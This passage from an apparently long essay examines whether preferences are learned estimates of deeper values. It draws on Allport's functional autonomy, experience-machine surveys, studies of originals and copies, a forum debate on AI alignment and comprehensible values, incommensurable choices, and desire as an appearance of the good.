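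If people have such values, many of their preferences could be estimates of them, but the values themselves would not be estimates of anything further. Without such values, preferences would have nothing to be accurate or inaccurate about. Both cases count against the strong version, but the weaker claim that many intuitions of value are learned estimates could still be true if the values are real.

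### When a means becomes an end

Even if the shopper first liked redness only because it went with good taste, she may now like redness itself. How someone came to have a desire doesn't settle what the desire is for. Mill made this point about money, and Allport built a theory of motivation on it. He used the term "functional autonomy" to mean that an adult's motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it.

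One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more strongly the longer he is away. Another is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when high standards cost him money. A third is a young mother who looks after a baby she didn't want because she fears what the neighbours will say. She comes to love the child, and stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal who uses up her savings.

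A cached value could explain why the banker still wants to go to sea but, as with Mill's miser, not why the desire grows. The mother is harder to explain this way, because years of bad outcomes with her son should have lowered any cached value. A defender of the learned-proxy view could answer that her son still gives her some pleasure, or that evolution has made parents' love unusually persistent. Allport's examples also describe types of people rather than particular people he observed.

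He also offers experimental evidence. W. C. Olson twice put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears to make them scratch. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements, although a microscope showed no irritation. Other rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept doing it when they were full. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but not that the rats had come to value it, because they may have been acting from habit, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever.

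McDougall objected that if skills could become motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives. Yet people generally walk and get dressed for some other purpose. Allport replied that a skill is a motive only while it is incomplete. A learner is eager to master driving, but once she can drive well, she drives mainly to get somewhere. Art, science and love are never complete, so they can hold a person's interest for life.

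This reply fits the learner driver better than the banker, since it is unclear what the banker left unfinished at sea. It also makes the theory difficult to test, because if a workman still cares about his craft after forty years, Allport can say that his skill is not yet perfect.

#### Whether it is rational to care about a proxy

A defender might accept that people come to care about proxies for their own sake and call this a mistake. Andreou (2024), in *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality*, argues that it need not be one. She is concerned with ideal instrumental rationality, which means pursuing one's ends as well as possible, whatever they are. Her argument has three steps:

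1. A proxy can be easy to recognize and still be messy, so that it leads to incomplete or cyclic preferences.
2. An ideally rational person may care about a proxy instead of what it stands for.
3. Incomplete and cyclic preferences are therefore not always irrational.

A person's preferences are incomplete if she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. They are cyclic if she prefers B to A and C to B, but also A to C. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that could produce a cycle. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current. Each week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. If 1,000 settings take him from no pain to agony, each increase may be too small for him to feel. If so, he prefers the higher setting and the money at every step. But he would much rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with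 $10 million.

How he feels could be a proxy for what the current is doing to his body. His feelings are easy to observe, but he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so his preferences are circular. This circularity is another possible result of limited perception. It would disappear if he cared only about the damage and could measure it exactly.

Many philosophers say that cyclic preferences are irrational because they can leave someone worse off by her own standards, as they did the coffee drinker who paid for a series of swaps. Andreou notes another view, that a rational person with disorderly preferences doesn't simply follow them. Even people with orderly preferences must sometimes take an option they don't prefer. Someone who owns a bottle of wine that gets better forever has to open it at some point, although waiting another year would always be better.

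In an earlier book, *Choosing Well*, she suggests that people in such cases also judge options as good or terrible, not just as better or worse than one another, so the man could stop at a setting that still leaves him with a good life. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (2024) examines whether these judgements can guide his choice in this way in Quinn's case. They may not be necessary, since he could also compare whole plans, such as stopping at 50 or at 900, without first judging any of them good or terrible.

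Her argument depends mostly on its second step, which is plausible if instrumental rationality doesn't tell people what their ends should be. If the shopper now wants redness as an end, she has no duty to go back to wanting taste. But if she still wants redness only for the sake of taste, ignoring news about the taste is a mistake by her own standards. We can't determine which case applies from her learning history alone, because it depends on what she wants now.

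A defender of the strong version can reply that the account was only meant to explain how people acquire preferences. That is reasonable, but the defender has then given up the claim that preferences are nothing but estimates.

### Caring about what one could never notice

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A woman in the machine would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in. If he was right, people seem to want a real friend even when an imaginary one would feel exactly the same.

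This is a problem for the view that people value friendship only for the pleasant experiences it brings, since the machine provides all of those. It is consistent with the more modest claim that people can evaluate only what reaches them in some way, because someone deciding whether to plug in has heard how the machine works.

#### What surveys show

People may refuse to plug into the experience machine for reasons other than a preference for reality. They may worry that the machine will break down, or feel that they can't abandon their families. In Nozick's first version, people come out every two years to choose new experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that in one study, 9 per cent of those who refused this version said, roughly, that getting out every two years would be depressing.

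Another possible reason is status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the question. He told three groups of 24 students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Only 13 per cent of those told they were really in a maximum security prison wanted to leave, compared with 50 per cent of those told they were really millionaires living in Monaco.

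If contact with reality mattered greatly to these students, we would expect more of them to have chosen it. But status quo bias favoured staying in the machine. Staying may also be reasonable rather than biased, because a student who leaves loses every friend she remembers.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. Boris must choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. 54.5 per cent of people said the machine would be best for him, whereas only 16 per cent of those who read Nozick's version would plug in themselves. About 12 points of the difference came from choosing for a stranger. *The experience machine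 and the expertise defense* (2019) also mentions people who would refuse the machine but advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could think that reality matters but that so much extra happiness matters more. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

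Rowland didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but only one of the 73 respondents said they would have chosen it. So most people seem to think reality is better when happiness is equal. The survey doesn't show how much better, since even a slight preference would decide between two equally happy lives. Rowland also changed other details of the story, so happiness may not explain the whole difference between his results and Weijers's.

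A defender of the learned-proxy account can reply that people have learned to distrust illusions. False friends have let them down and false beliefs have got them into trouble, so they dislike deception even when told it will do no harm. Greene explained the footbridge case in a similar way. The reply could be tested by asking people who have had good experiences in artificial worlds whether they would enter the machine. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where some users find meaning and fulfilment. If years in such environments made people more willing to enter, that would support the reply. Even then, those who still preferred reality might have learned to value it as an end.

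#### Originals and duplicates

People also care about undetectable differences between physical objects. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to show young children a machine that seemed to make perfect copies of objects. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were emotionally attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but they did not prefer the original of another kind of valuable object to its copy.

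If a child had learned to like only how her blanket looks and feels, a perfect copy should have been just as good. She must also keep track of which blanket is hers. A learner could do this by storing a value for that particular blanket, which has been with her on hundreds of comforting nights. The results fit the learned-proxy account if "feature" includes an object's history, but the simple rule for redness can't explain them. Some children may also have doubted that the copy was perfect.

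The royal object is harder to explain this way, because no child had received comfort from it. George Newman and Paul Bloom (2012) asked adults about imaginary cases in which someone duplicates an original object, such as a painting. They concluded that people value the original partly because it is the result of a unique creative act, and partly because the artist touched it. A defender of the proxy view might say that contact does pass on dirt and disease, so people learn to treat touch as a cue and then apply it too widely. Participants might also have been thinking of the resale price. But someone who admires a creative act values what the artist did, and may not be using the painting as evidence of any further benefit.

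#### Whether people can care about what they can't comprehend

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous forum writer Q Home, is about how to build AI systems that don't damage what people care about. Q Home argues that, by default, people care only about things they could, at least in principle, easily comprehend or control. Someone can want a diamond, or an image of one, but is unlikely to care about the quantum entanglements between its atoms and other objects. Q Home reasons that people couldn't have pursued such things in the past, and that new values grow out of old ones.

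Another forum user, TsviBT, disagreed, and argued that part of the point of a friendship is that one never fully understands the friend's mind and can always be surprised by it. Boredom and fun also direct people towards things they don't yet understand. On this view, a person can value something without ever having a complete idea of what it is.

Q Home answered that people care only about the comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. A person can want a random number generator to keep working as it does, without understanding how it works or being able to predict the next number. In the same way, she can want her friend to stay himself. TsviBT replied that this describes only how people pursue their values in the short term, not the values themselves.

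David Manheim objected that for thousands of years people made food more delicious without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. They tried things and kept what they liked. Q Home answered that a taste for good food doesn't require any chemistry, and that whatever in the brain judges flavours could count as part of a person's ability to comprehend. Manheim thought that people don't comprehend these judgements at all, but simply make them and find reasons afterwards.

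If comprehension includes every judgement a person's brain can make, Q Home's principle is almost certainly true but rules out very little. If it means conscious understanding, Manheim's cooks are a good counterexample. They chose by flavour without knowing what it was a sign of, as the learned-proxy account would lead us to expect. Friendship is different because a woman who has learned to like her friend's jokes and kindness may also want his life to go well after they lose touch, which she will never be able to observe.

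### More than one target

The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown deny that all of a person's choices serve a single good. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, they consider a university choosing between two job candidates. The first is the better researcher, with 62 points to 40 on a citation-based measure, but the second is the better teacher, with a student rating of 7 out of 10 to 4. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown think no common scale determines whether 22 points of research outweigh 3 points of teaching.

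Without a common scale, a person can still rank her options separately on each value. But combining the rankings can produce a cycle, as in this example of three flats, where 1 is best:

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on location and size, flat 2 beats flat 3 on location and rent, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent and size. If she prefers whichever flat wins on more features, she has no best flat. Adding an option can also reverse her choice. In a second example with seven features, flat 1 has the best average rank, 1.86, when all three flats are available. If someone else takes flat 2, flat 3 beats flat 1 on four of the seven features, so she would switch to flat 3.

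Walasek and Brown also cite evidence that people struggle to put a price on pain. In experiments by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues, the amount people paid for pain relief depended strongly on how much money they had available. If people could convert both pain and money into units of one good, pricing pain should have been easier. Happiness doesn't look like a single good either. Studies usually find at least three distinguishable parts of well-being, and income predicts how satisfied people are with their lives but not how happy they feel.

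One objection is that people do make such choices, sometimes without hesitation. The psychologist Jonathan Baron imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. A treatment would increase her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000, and she would accept it at once. Baron takes this as evidence that she can weigh the two risks on one scale. Walasek and Brown answer that she could follow a simpler rule, such as dealing with the most serious danger first.

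Evolutionary fitness is another possible common scale, though evolution could have given people separate rules for choosing food and mates, with no way to trade one for the other. Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but argue that many puzzling inconsistencies would be less surprising without one. The experiments on imprecise perception offer another explanation for some of these inconsistencies, since people may have a common scale but judge imprecisely where things fall on it.

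Ranks also leave out how much a person cares about each thing. Most people would accept a slightly worse location to save $1,000 a month in rent, but not to save $1. A person could follow a rule like this by setting a limit on rent, but the limit would depend on how much she cares about the location.

A defender of the learned-proxy account can accept that people have several targets, with different cues for each. The shopper could learn which tomatoes taste good and which neighbours are honest without putting taste and honesty on one scale. But if she has to choose between them, and her choice reflects how much each matters to her, that weighting is not an estimate of taste or of honesty. The strong version of the account would need a further good by which to trade them off, and Walasek and Brown doubt that people have one.

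### Desire as an appearance of the good

Critics who reject the strong version may still hold that preferences can be mistaken. Some philosophers, including Dennis Stampe, Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum, have proposed versions of the idea that to desire something is for it to appear good. They compare desire to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after a person measures them. Similarly, a third glass of wine can seem good to someone who is sure it would be bad for her.

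On this view, a desire is mistaken if its object is not good in the way it appears to be, even if the desire is not a proxy for anything else. A man who wants revenge may be wrong because revenge is not worth having, even if he never wanted it as a means to safety or respect. Under the strong version of the learned-proxy account, his desire could be wrong only if it were a poor guide to some other good.

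The two views can be partly combined. Experience affects how things look, and it could also affect what seems good, so a shopper's years of dinners could explain why red tomatoes appeal to her. She would then have learned the desire, but she could still want the tomato itself. Similarly, the banker's working life may have taught him to see something good in being at sea that he now wants for its own sake.

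Critics of this view point out that babies and rats want things but probably have no concept of goodness. Defenders can reply that something can look round to an animal with no concept of a circle. Another objection is that people sometimes seem to want things because they are bad, as when someone in despair wants to ruin what she has made. A defender would have to find something in the ruin that appears good to her, such as relief or control, and finding it could become as easy as finding another target for the watch.

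The comparison with perception is also weakest where people most need it. Anyone can check the two lines with a ruler, and people can check some appearances of goodness too, such as by drinking the wine and seeing how they feel the next day. But if a life of adventure seems better to one woman and a quiet life seems better to her sister, each may live happily with her choice, and their happiness won't show that either was mistaken.
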